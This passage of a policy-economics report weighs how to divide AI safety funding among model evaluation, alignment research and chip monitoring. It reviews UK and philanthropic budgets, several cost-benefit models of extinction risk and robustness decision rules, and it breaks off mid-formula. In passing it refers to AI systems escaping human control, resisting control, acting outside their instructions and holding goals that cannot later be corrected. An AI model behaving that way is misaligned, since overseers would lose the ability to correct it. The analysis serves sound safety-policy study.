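# Dividing AI safety spending between evaluation, alignment research and compute governance when harm may be irreversible

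## What AI safety money buys, who spends it and why the choice is hard

AI safety is work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems behave in ways nobody intended. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies pay for this work, which includes testing AI systems, researching how to make them behave as intended, and controlling the specialised chips they run on. Dividing money between these is difficult because some of the possible harms would be irreversible and experts disagree about how likely those harms are.

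Suppose a finance ministry or a foundation has £100 million to spend and three proposals to consider. One would expand a testing institute, another would fund grants for alignment research, and the third would set up a system for monitoring AI chips. The budget is too small to fund all three in full.

### What each proposal would pay for

The testing institute would spend the money on evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, tests, access and computing power needed to find out what an AI system can do and tends to do. Results can come quickly where an institute already exists. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before companies release them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so extra money there goes into a working organisation. A country starting from nothing would first have to recruit scientists and persuade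 companies to cooperate. The staff and their methods stay useful even if AI progress turns out slower than feared, because governments will still want to know what AI systems can do. Individual tests go out of date sooner, as models become too capable for them.

Funding alone does not guarantee evaluators access to AI models. In September 2026 President Donald Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, to withhold their latest models from British testers until US labs had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said afterwards that his government had worked with the White House to keep its access. Evaluators who do get access may still be unable to publish all their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws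 on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outside readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

A grant also cannot confer legal authority. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that when Narayan announced plans for stronger safeguards, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". An institute without regulatory power can find and report a danger, but someone else has to stop the release.

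The grants proposal would pay for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The AI Security Institute already runs a similar fund, the Alignment Project. Its grants come with access to computing power and mentoring from the institute's scientists, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* from DSIT, the British science and technology ministry. The government announced the project in the summer of 2025 and awarded the first grants in February 2026, so researchers waited about half a year for funding, and findings take longer still.

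Alignment grants produce knowledge and trained people. Slower AI progress should help, because it gives the knowledge longer to build up before very powerful systems arrive. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models safety research as a growing stock of knowledge that lowers every later risk, so early spending protects more of what follows. Gan's baseline assumes that this knowledge neither decays nor becomes less effective on stronger systems. That is optimistic, because alignment methods must work on models that nobody has built yet. Gan relaxes the assumption in a separate exercise.

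Chip monitoring is a form of compute governance, which uses chips and data centres as a point at which authorities can monitor, limit or verify AI development ("compute" means computing power). The money would pay for engineers, inspectors and software, and perhaps for mechanisms inside the chips. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes grants to two think tanks, the Center for New American Security and RAND, for early research that includes on-chip enforcement. Chips are suited to monitoring because inspectors can detect and count them. Gan, drawing on earlier work, notes that chip monitoring can verify rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or only running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, which makes systems more powerful, when both use the same machines.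 A monitoring scheme would also have to reach well beyond the leading developers, since less than half of the world's AI compute probably goes to them, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

This proposal depends on law more than the other two. A foundation can fund the design, but only a government can require data centres to report or chipmakers to add a mechanism, and a rule in one country may not cover chips elsewhere. Reporting duties could begin soon after a law takes effect. A hardware mechanism would probably take years to have much effect, because it has to go into new chips while older ones without it stay in use. If AI progress turned out slow, the scheme would leave a register of chips, trained inspectors and a legal power, none of which a government could create quickly later. It would also have running costs and intrude on ordinary businesses,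 with little benefit in the meantime.

### Irreversible harm, tail risk and deep uncertainty

Harm is irreversible when no later decision or spending can repair it, as with human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Size alone does not make a harm irreversible. If a large AI laboratory went bankrupt, investors could lose billions, but other firms would hire its staff and buy its chips, and work in the field would continue.

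A cyberattack on hospitals is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists hospitals and the energy grid among the essential infrastructure that AI-assisted hacking puts at greater risk. Engineers can restore the systems and the government can pay for better defences, but the loss is irreversible for patients who die without treatment and for their families. Decisions about safety budgets usually focus on society as a whole, which can recover from such a disaster.

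Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and strangers have copied them, nobody can recall them. The release is then irreversible, but whether it leads to irreversible harm depends on what the model can do and how well defenders adapt. A permanent loss of human control over AI would itself be an irreversible harm, because people could no longer make the decision to correct it.

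Gan's model puts this in mathematical form. Loss of control is an "absorbing" state, one that a process can enter and never leave. Danger adds up over time into a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

*H* can only grow, so no later action removes a risk that people have already run. In Gan's main scenario, *H* equals log 4, or about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 percent, and three quarters of that hazard falls in the second half of the climb in capability. A safeguard that halves the hazard from the start would therefore bring the probability down to 50 percent. The same safeguard would bring it down to about 58 percent if it were ready only at the halfway point, and would have no effect if it were ready only at the end. With a reversible harm, even a late remedy can undo part of the damage.

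Tail risk is the risk of unlikely but extremely bad outcomes, which lie in the thin end, or tail, of a probability distribution. A one-in-a-hundred chance of ten million deaths has the same expected loss as 100,000 certain deaths, although in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred nothing happens and the money spent on prevention looks wasted. Epidemics are a standard example. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which domain experts and practised forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain laboratory troubleshooting tests. The risk could still be small after that increase, but the expected loss would also be five times as large.

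Tail risk and irreversible harm overlap but are not the same. A severe epidemic could be a tail risk that a society can still recover from. Anyone who accepts the 75 percent figure in Gan's scenario considers loss of control the most likely outcome, not a tail risk.

That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents the results as what follows from such judgments, not as estimates of the true probability. Other experts would put the number far lower. Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to outcomes. Fire insurers do not face it because they have decades of fire records, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems permanently escaping human control.

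Gan runs the calculation a second time with a 25 percent starting probability of catastrophe. Taking computing power from customers and using it early for safety research cuts the probability from 75 to 51 percent in the first run and from 25 to 14 percent in the second. A funder would value a reduction of 24 percentage points quite differently from one of 11, but the rule for deciding whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power is the same in both runs. Disagreement about probabilities can therefore matter a lot for one decision and hardly at all for a related one.

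The model, like the number, is open to dispute. Gan assumes that half of the hazard comes from time spent around capable systems and half from each step up in capability. Slower development lengthens the exposure and doesn't make the steps less dangerous, though it gives safety researchers more time. Two experts could agree on 75 percent and still disagree about whether slowing down would help.

### Who spends what

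Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes Britain's AI Security Institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading AI models. The government's 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. An opinion column in Mint puts its annual budget at about £66 million and that of the equivalent US agency at $10 million. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the British budget is roughly nine times the American one, although Britain has no AI developer on the scale of those in the US.

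On 24 October 2026 the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The sum is hard to judge because the announcement gives no period for it. At £66 million a year, it would fund the institute for a little under two years. Spread over three years, it would raise annual spending by about 60 percent.

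The £120 million is part of a larger package. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, from the British technology industry's trade association, counts more than £415 million for AI security within a total of over £700 million for AI. The Treasury lists four security items:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats;
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute;
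- £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical computer systems;
- £60 million for a national cyber defence programme.

The Budget of 28 October also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Less than a third of the £415 million goes to the institute that tests AI models. Most of the rest goes to strengthening society's defences against attacks and diseases, which competes for money with all three proposals before the ministry. None of the Treasury's four items funds chip monitoring.

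Public money for alignment research is smaller. DSIT reported in February 2026 that over £27 million was available through the Alignment Project, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and that the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries. If those projects shared the whole sum equally, each would receive about £450,000. A second round was due to open in summer 2026. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services all support the fund, so some of this nominally public money comes from the industry whose products the researchers study.

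Among foundations, Coefficient Giving (known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy) and its main funding partner, Good Ventures, provide a large share of the giving by their own account. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also run funds and advise donors. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropy for climate risk, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies roughly $450–750 million for the latter. Its grants reach all three kinds of work: hacking and biology tests that government institutes now use, research on keeping AI systems under control even when they resist, and the studies of on-chip enforcement. Coefficient Giving also says it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. It makes this claim in an appeal for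 new donors, which is a reason to discount it somewhat. In support, it argues more persuasively that policy groups in particular need money from several sources, because a group's funders affect how others see it.

AI companies also support safety work, largely with computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, among other measures. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for research, based on a sample week that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* dates to 13–20 July 2026. The share was about 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted computing power as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, as Soni explains in *Anthropic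 says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company also notes, in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. But the figures cover one week at one company, which sorted its own work without a standard method to follow. The 6 percent also leaves out the computing power that serves customers, so safety's share of all the company's computing power is lower.

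Public budgets look small beside developers' budgets. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion. The British institute's £120 million ($161 million) equals about six days of those expenses. Gan reports that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, so the gap has probably widened since.

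### The two questions in a budget

Every funder has to decide how much to spend in total and how to divide it. Proposed targets for the total are far above current practice. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems over four years, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. These shares are measured against different totals than Anthropic's 6 percent, so the comparison is rough. The right total depends on how much weight a funder gives to an irreparable loss.

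Dividing the money is hard because the three investments partly depend on one another. A test can reveal a dangerous tendency that alignment researchers do not know how to fix, and writing rules for chips requires some evidence about which systems warrant attention. When the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, robustness and flexibility become important. A robust choice does acceptably across many possible states of the world without revision. A flexible choice leaves good later choices open, so that the funder can use new information.

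## How large a budget an irreversible catastrophe can justify

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of around $10 million when they judge health, safety and environmental rules. Several researchers have applied the same method to AI, where the risk falls on everyone at once. The justified budget ranges from nothing to most of a country's income, depending on their assumptions.

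### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop powerful AI and asks how much society should pay to make extinction less likely. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and led the United States to give up about 4 percent of its GDP in response. This shows that people accept large losses to avoid a risk of that size, though Jones does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

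The model has one representative person, who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, meaning anything that lowers the risk. The choice covers a single period of about ten years. At the end of it humanity either dies out, with probability *δ*(*x*), or survives and enjoys a future worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *β* *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

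Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction, or utility, that consumption brings, and *β* reduces the weight of the future slightly because it comes later. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar does equal good in either use. Spent on consumption, that dollar brings some satisfaction now. Spent on mitigation, it buys a slightly better chance of living on. Jones sets the two equal and rearranges them into

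*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, so the left side is spending relative to consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption: $10 million divided by the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year is about 180.

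Jones first tries deliberately low numbers. If 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by a hundredth of 1 percent, and the risk is 1 percent, then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

or a little under 2 percent of GDP. The three factors multiply, so anyone who thinks that spending is half as effective gets half the budget.

For a full solution Jones has to say how risk responds to money. He assumes

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*) *δ*₀ + *φ* *δ*₀ e^(−*αx*).

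Without any spending, the risk is *δ*₀, and money can remove at most a share *φ* of it. As spending rises, the removable part shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, at a pace set by *α*. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best budget is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent.

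Most of the gap between 1.8 and 15.8 percent comes from effectiveness, which is 0.275 at the baseline optimum, more than 27 times the figure in the short sum. The other two factors are smaller than in the short sum. The remaining risk is 0.67 percent, and the value of life is about 100 years of consumption, because the person is ten years older when the danger arrives, discounts the future and has less to consume in the meantime. Jones calls the lower effectiveness figure plausible and sets the baseline by assumption, and neither comes from measured results of safety work.

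Changing one assumption at a time gives the following budgets:

| Assumption | Best budget, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
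| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

The justified budget shrinks when safety spending is less effective, because the money buys less safety, but also when spending is much more effective, because less money is enough. A discovery that makes safety research more productive therefore does not by itself justify a larger total.

### When the best budget is zero

Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying the uncertain quantities. He drew the risk uniformly from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of the runs therefore produced a budget above zero but below 1 percent of GDP, the range where actual spending lies.

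The condition for spending nothing compares the first dollar's cost with its benefit. Jones approximates it as

*ξ* × *T* × WTP < 1.

WTP stands for willingness to pay, the expected value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline it is about 0.6. *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), and *T* is the number of years of spending (10). The product of the three is 3, so spending is worthwhile. If mitigation were one-fifth as effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. In Jones's exact formula, with all other values at baseline, spending stops being worthwhile when the ten-year risk drops to about 0.25 percent.

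Some economists would start with a lower estimate of the risk. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. Thompson argues that a patient system with no rivals might gain more by taking part of what humans produce each year than by destroying them.

The zeros also depend on how Jones's risk curve begins. In the baseline, spending 1 percent of GDP every year for ten years, about $3 trillion for the United States, lowers the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points. The curve leaves out cheap early opportunities, which a young field probably has, such as the first serious test of whether a model can help to build a biological weapon. If the first few billion dollars achieve far more than the curve allows, a modest budget makes sense in many of the runs that now show zero. This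 makes the zeros weak evidence against a £100 million programme and the 8.1 percent average weak evidence for spending trillions.

Jones told Dave Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not say "exactly what the right number is", but that it is far above current spending. He put the minimum at 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is roughly 400 to 700 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024, based on Coefficient Giving's estimate.

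### How much risk a planner would accept

Jones takes the arrival of powerful AI as given, but Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether it would be worth having at all. They work out how much extinction risk a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept in return for much faster growth. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable.

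They break that probability into four parts. Transformative AI, which can do all economically valuable work better than people, arrives with probability *p*₁. It takes over the important decisions with probability *p*₂, and its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability *p*₃. If the goals are right at first, there is still a probability *p*₄ that nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be wrong. Catastrophe can come by either route:

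p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four are at 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent. The second route adds something Jones leaves out, because in his model the danger comes once and then passes.

In their preferred case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. That limit depends heavily on risk aversion, written *θ*, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The 0.28 percent figure assumes *θ* = 1.5. The limit rises to 45 percent at *θ* = 1 and falls to about 0.001 percent at *θ* = 2. When *θ* is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so people who are already comfortable gain little from immense wealth and could lose everything. At *θ* = 1 there is no ceiling, so decades of explosive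 growth can outweigh a large chance of extinction.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a *θ* of 1.5 because most estimates from individual behaviour are above 1. They add that it is unclear whether we can infer anything from such behaviour about humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

The tolerable risk of 0.28 percent also depends on the minimum level of consumption, interpreted as subsistence, at which the formula sets utility to zero. The equations give 0.28 percent only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. If it were 100 times the minimum, they would give about 6 percent. The planner would still be cautious, but many existing estimates of the risk would fall below that limit.

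Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay for safety if nobody can stop AI development. At *θ* = 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The economy in this calculation grows by 30 percent a year, so consumption would return to its initial level in about seven years, but a finance ministry has to pay for safety out of today's income.

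The model also assumes that the payment eliminates the risk entirely, because it has no equation for how spending reduces risk. The 87.5 percent is therefore what complete protection would be worth if it were available. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world vastly underinvests in AI safety, but that follows only if additional spending would reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile. Jones's model is more informative on this point because it includes an explicit assumption about how spending affects risk.

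### Counting only people alive today

Some of the best-known arguments for preventing extinction come from longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter greatly. Trillions of people may live after us if humanity survives, and extinction would prevent all those lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think that democratic governments cannot base policy on this argument because it would require sacrifices so extreme that voters would remove them from office. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should cut medical care, social security and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and it might build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation.

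Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and published estimates, mainly the philosopher Toby Ord's, imply a risk of about 1.85 percent that one will occur during the decade. The package would cost less than $400 billion, and they expect it to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

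The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

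These are cautious choices for the value of a life and the discount rate. With more typical ones and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider the better estimate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The method still limits spending. By the cautious calculation, a $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, though a group of countries could sensibly share the cost.

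The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their estimate implies that the package reduces risk more than twenty times as much per dollar as the first 1 percent of GDP does in Jones's baseline, which also rests on judgment. The comparison is rough, because Shulman and Thornley include wars and pandemics and count disasters that some people survive. Despite differing so much on effectiveness, all three conclude that governments spend too little.

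People can also care about human survival without accepting the longtermist premise. They may find it terrible to be the generation that ended humanity, and the value of a statistical life does not capture this. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund refuges and other protection that mostly benefits the distant future where citizens are willing to pay for it.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, and Shulman and Thornley do not estimate separately how much this part reduces risk. By their cautious method, the spending would be justified if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. A £100 million programme like the ministry's, at about $134 million, would need to lower the risk by only one in five million to justify its cost, counting only the American lives it might save. Advocates of any of the three proposals could claim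 a reduction that small.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

All the calculations so far put a finite value on extinction. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that without such a limit the expected loss can become infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. Climate change was his example, but the reasoning is general. It needs three assumptions:

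- An extra unit of consumption becomes more and more valuable, without limit, as consumption falls towards zero. The standard utility functions in economics have this property.
- Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes spread, so people have to estimate the spread from limited experience.
- Nothing that people know in advance rules out damage beyond a certain size.

The second assumption produces a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially. If people knew the spread exactly, they could use the bell curve, whose extremes become rare very fast. When they estimate the spread from a few observations, they have to allow for the chance that it is larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads gives the *t*-distribution, whose extremes are much more likely. Better data reduce this effect, but no finite record contains enough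 extreme disasters to remove it.

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a simplified version to show why the sum can grow without limit. He assumes that the probability of consumption falling below a level *c* is proportional to *c*^(*k*+1), and that utility is proportional to −*c*^(1−*α*). Here *α* is risk aversion, like Growiec and Prettner's *θ*, and a small *k* means a fat tail. Expected utility is finite only if *α* is less than *k* + 2.

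With *k* = 1 and *α* = 3.5, a disaster that leaves people with a tenth as much consumption is 100 times less likely but about 316 times as bad. Each further tenfold drop therefore adds about three times as much expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. With the same tail and *α* = 1.5, each drop is still 100 times less likely but only about three times as bad, so the additions shrink quickly and the total is finite. A fat tail alone therefore does not make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman's version is stronger because he puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total ruin much more likely than it is here.

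Nordhaus disputes the assumption that avoiding catastrophe has unlimited value. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and society could deflect it for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, society should pay even if the probability of a collision were one in 10²⁰ or far lower. Nobody behaves like this, and Nordhaus finds it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

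He also argued from the evidence that past collapses in consumption do not seem to have a tail fat enough for the theorem to apply, and that data on ancient climates put an upper bound on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases. This reply is much weaker for AI, because we have no past data on superintelligent systems from which to set a bound, and past economic disasters provide little evidence about a disaster caused by a new technology.

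Nordhaus's most useful point for a funder is that the theorem describes only the size of the expected loss, while a budget depends on how much of that loss an action can prevent. If no available technology could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they could do would have no bearing on the budget for asteroid defence. The same reasoning applies in Jones's model to the part of the risk that money cannot remove. A scenario whose outcome no test, research result or chip rule could change should not raise spending on any of them.

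To keep the result finite, Weitzman had introduced a value for civilisation's survival, similar to the value of a statistical life. The right policy depends heavily on that number, which he presumed was very large. Returning to the debate in a symposium with Nordhaus and the economist Robert Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form.

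If the value of an extra unit of consumption has a limit, a fat tail no longer automatically dominates the decision. Suppose an extra unit can never be worth more than 1,000 times what it is worth today. A one-in-10,000 chance of reaching that limit adds 0.1 to its expected value. A 5 percent chance that consumption halves, which makes an extra unit four times as valuable when *α* is 2, adds 0.2. The moderate, fairly likely disaster then justifies more protection than the extreme one. Jones's budgets stay finite because his model has such a limit, with extinction treated as a loss to each person of a finite number of years of consumption.

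### Whether tiny probabilities can justify any spending

A common objection to this reasoning is that it seems to let anyone with a frightening enough story claim the whole budget. However small the probability of a catastrophe, the expected harm is enormous if the catastrophe would be bad enough.

Jones's baseline model does not have this problem. In it, the best budget is zero when the risk is 0.1 percent, even though the harm is the death of everyone alive. The cut-off below which the best budget is zero is about a quarter of 1 percent, and published estimates of the AI risk lie on both sides of it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answers were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, which are not tiny probabilities. Growiec and Prettner list 0.38 percent for a group of practised forecasters and less than 0.01 percent for the AI scientist Yann LeCun.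 Such estimates often refer to the rest of the century, in which case the forecasters' figure, converted to a single decade, would also fall below the cut-off. With LeCun's estimate, the best budget is zero unless safety work is much more effective than Jones assumes.

The objection becomes serious once the value at stake has no limit. Under Jones's formula and his valuation of future generations, a one-in-a-million risk justifies some spending only if at least about 1,200 future generations count, each as large as today's population, or roughly ten trillion people. Longtermists do discuss populations in the trillions. With ten times as many people, a risk of one in ten million would be enough, and still larger populations would justify spending on still smaller risks, with no natural limit.

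In a similar case, Growiec and Prettner suppose that the yearly risk of extinction rises as the economy grows but never exceeds one in a million. With *θ* = 1, where utility has no ceiling, the planner would give up between 0.2 and 86 percent of consumption every year to avoid this risk, depending on the growth rate and how much the planner discounts the future. That range is too wide to guide a finance ministry.

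A small change in a substantial risk is a different matter. The £100 million programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by only one in five million because the programme is small, but the risk it works on is around 1 percent. Public safety spending, on road barriers for example, often works like this, and people don't generally dismiss it as a trick of large numbers. Governments base the value of a statistical life on what people pay to cut their risk of death by around one in 10,000.

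Engineers can compare deaths on roads with and without barriers, but nobody can observe whether a grant lowered the risk of extinction by one in five million. The grant might have raised the risk, for example if the research also helped companies build more powerful systems. Cost-benefit analysis with a finite value of life justifies only finite spending, but at this scale almost any programme passes if its supporters can give a plausible account of how it would help.

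### From the total to the division

Jones treats mitigation as a single good, as do Growiec and Prettner. In Jones's model, *x* covers testing, alignment research, chip monitoring and everything else that lowers the risk, and one parameter sets how well they work together. It can also include lost output that involves no public spending, like most of the cost of Covid-19, so his percentages may cover more than public budgets. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. Even if the field had since grown fiftyfold, 1 percent of US GDP would come to about $15 million a year per person. Most of a budget that size would have to take other forms, such as computing power or the output lost by developing AI more slowly.

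The models also provide little help in dividing the budget. Suppose the ministry knew how much each of its three proposals would reduce the same risk per pound. It would put the next pound wherever the reduction was largest. To convert these reductions into money, it would multiply all three by the same value of life. Raising that value from $5 million to $15 million increases the best budget in Jones's model from 8.3 to 20.2 percent of GDP, but it doesn't change how the proposals rank. Counting future generations has the same two effects. People who disagree strongly about longtermism could therefore agree on how to divide £100 million.

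To rank the proposals, the ministry would need to estimate each one's effectiveness separately and have some idea of how spending on one changes the value of the others. Related work helps with part of this. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck study how to choose between several catastrophes, and Gan's model separates safety research from other uses of computing power.

Jones's framework is especially poorly suited to testing. A test lowers the risk only when somebody acts on the result, but in his model the person decides once and learns nothing more before facing the danger, so information has no value. The case for alignment research and chip monitoring also changes when a later government can expand or drop them. A ministry whose advisers put the risk anywhere between 0.01 and 10 percent cannot agree on the model's first input, so it also needs decision rules that don't require probabilities.

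## Robustness: choosing what holds up when probabilities are unknown

Statisticians and policy analysts have proposed several rules for choosing between options when people cannot agree on the probabilities. The rules often lead to different choices, as an invented example shows.

Suppose the ministry can spend its £100 million on evaluation, alignment research or compute governance, or split it equally among the three. Its advisers think three states of the world are possible: alignment research succeeds in time, it is too slow but tests reveal AI systems' dangerous tendencies, or it is too slow and tests miss them. The table gives invented figures for the percentage chance of catastrophe under each option in each state.

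| Option | Research succeeds | Research too slow, danger shows in tests | Research too slow, danger hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| Alignment research | 3 | 20 | 36 |
| Compute governance | 9 | 14 | 25 |
| Even split | 5 | 13 | 30 |

Spending everything on alignment research gives the lowest risk when the research succeeds, and spending everything on evaluation does so when tests reveal the danger. Compute governance is best when the danger is hidden, because limits on chips can work even if nobody knows what is wrong with a system. The even split is second best in every state, and its risk is always lower than the average risk of the three single investments. The example therefore assumes that the three support one another, or that the first pounds spent on each do the most good.

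### Four rules, four choices

Expected value needs a probability for each state. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, and *r*(*a*, *s*) is the risk of option *a* in that state, the rule is to choose the option with the lowest value of

Σ *p*(*s*) × *r*(*a*, *s*),

where Σ means the sum over all states. Suppose the advisers give research an 80 percent chance of success and each of the other states 10 percent. The expected risk of alignment research is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 36 = 8.0 percent, the lowest of the four. The split comes close, at 8.3 percent.

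The statistician Abraham Wald wanted a rule for people who have no such probabilities. One of his examples is an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods after checking only a sample, without knowing how many of the goods are defective. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, defines a minimax solution as a decision plan *δ*₀ for which

sup *r*(*F*, *δ*₀) ≤ sup *r*(*F*, *δ*) for every other plan *δ*.

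Here *F* is the unknown state of the world, *r* is the expected loss, and "sup" means the highest value *r* can reach in any state. The person chooses the plan whose worst case is least bad. Wald had already defined such rules in a 1939 paper, according to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*. He minimized the maximum loss, hence "minimax". People who count gains maximize the minimum gain and call the same rule "maximin". In the example, the worst risks are 40, 36, 25 and 30 percent, so the ministry chooses compute governance.

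Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in the same state. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, defines the loss from an act *f* in state *i* as

*L*(*f*; *i*) = max *I*(*f*′; *i*) − *I*(*f*; *i*),

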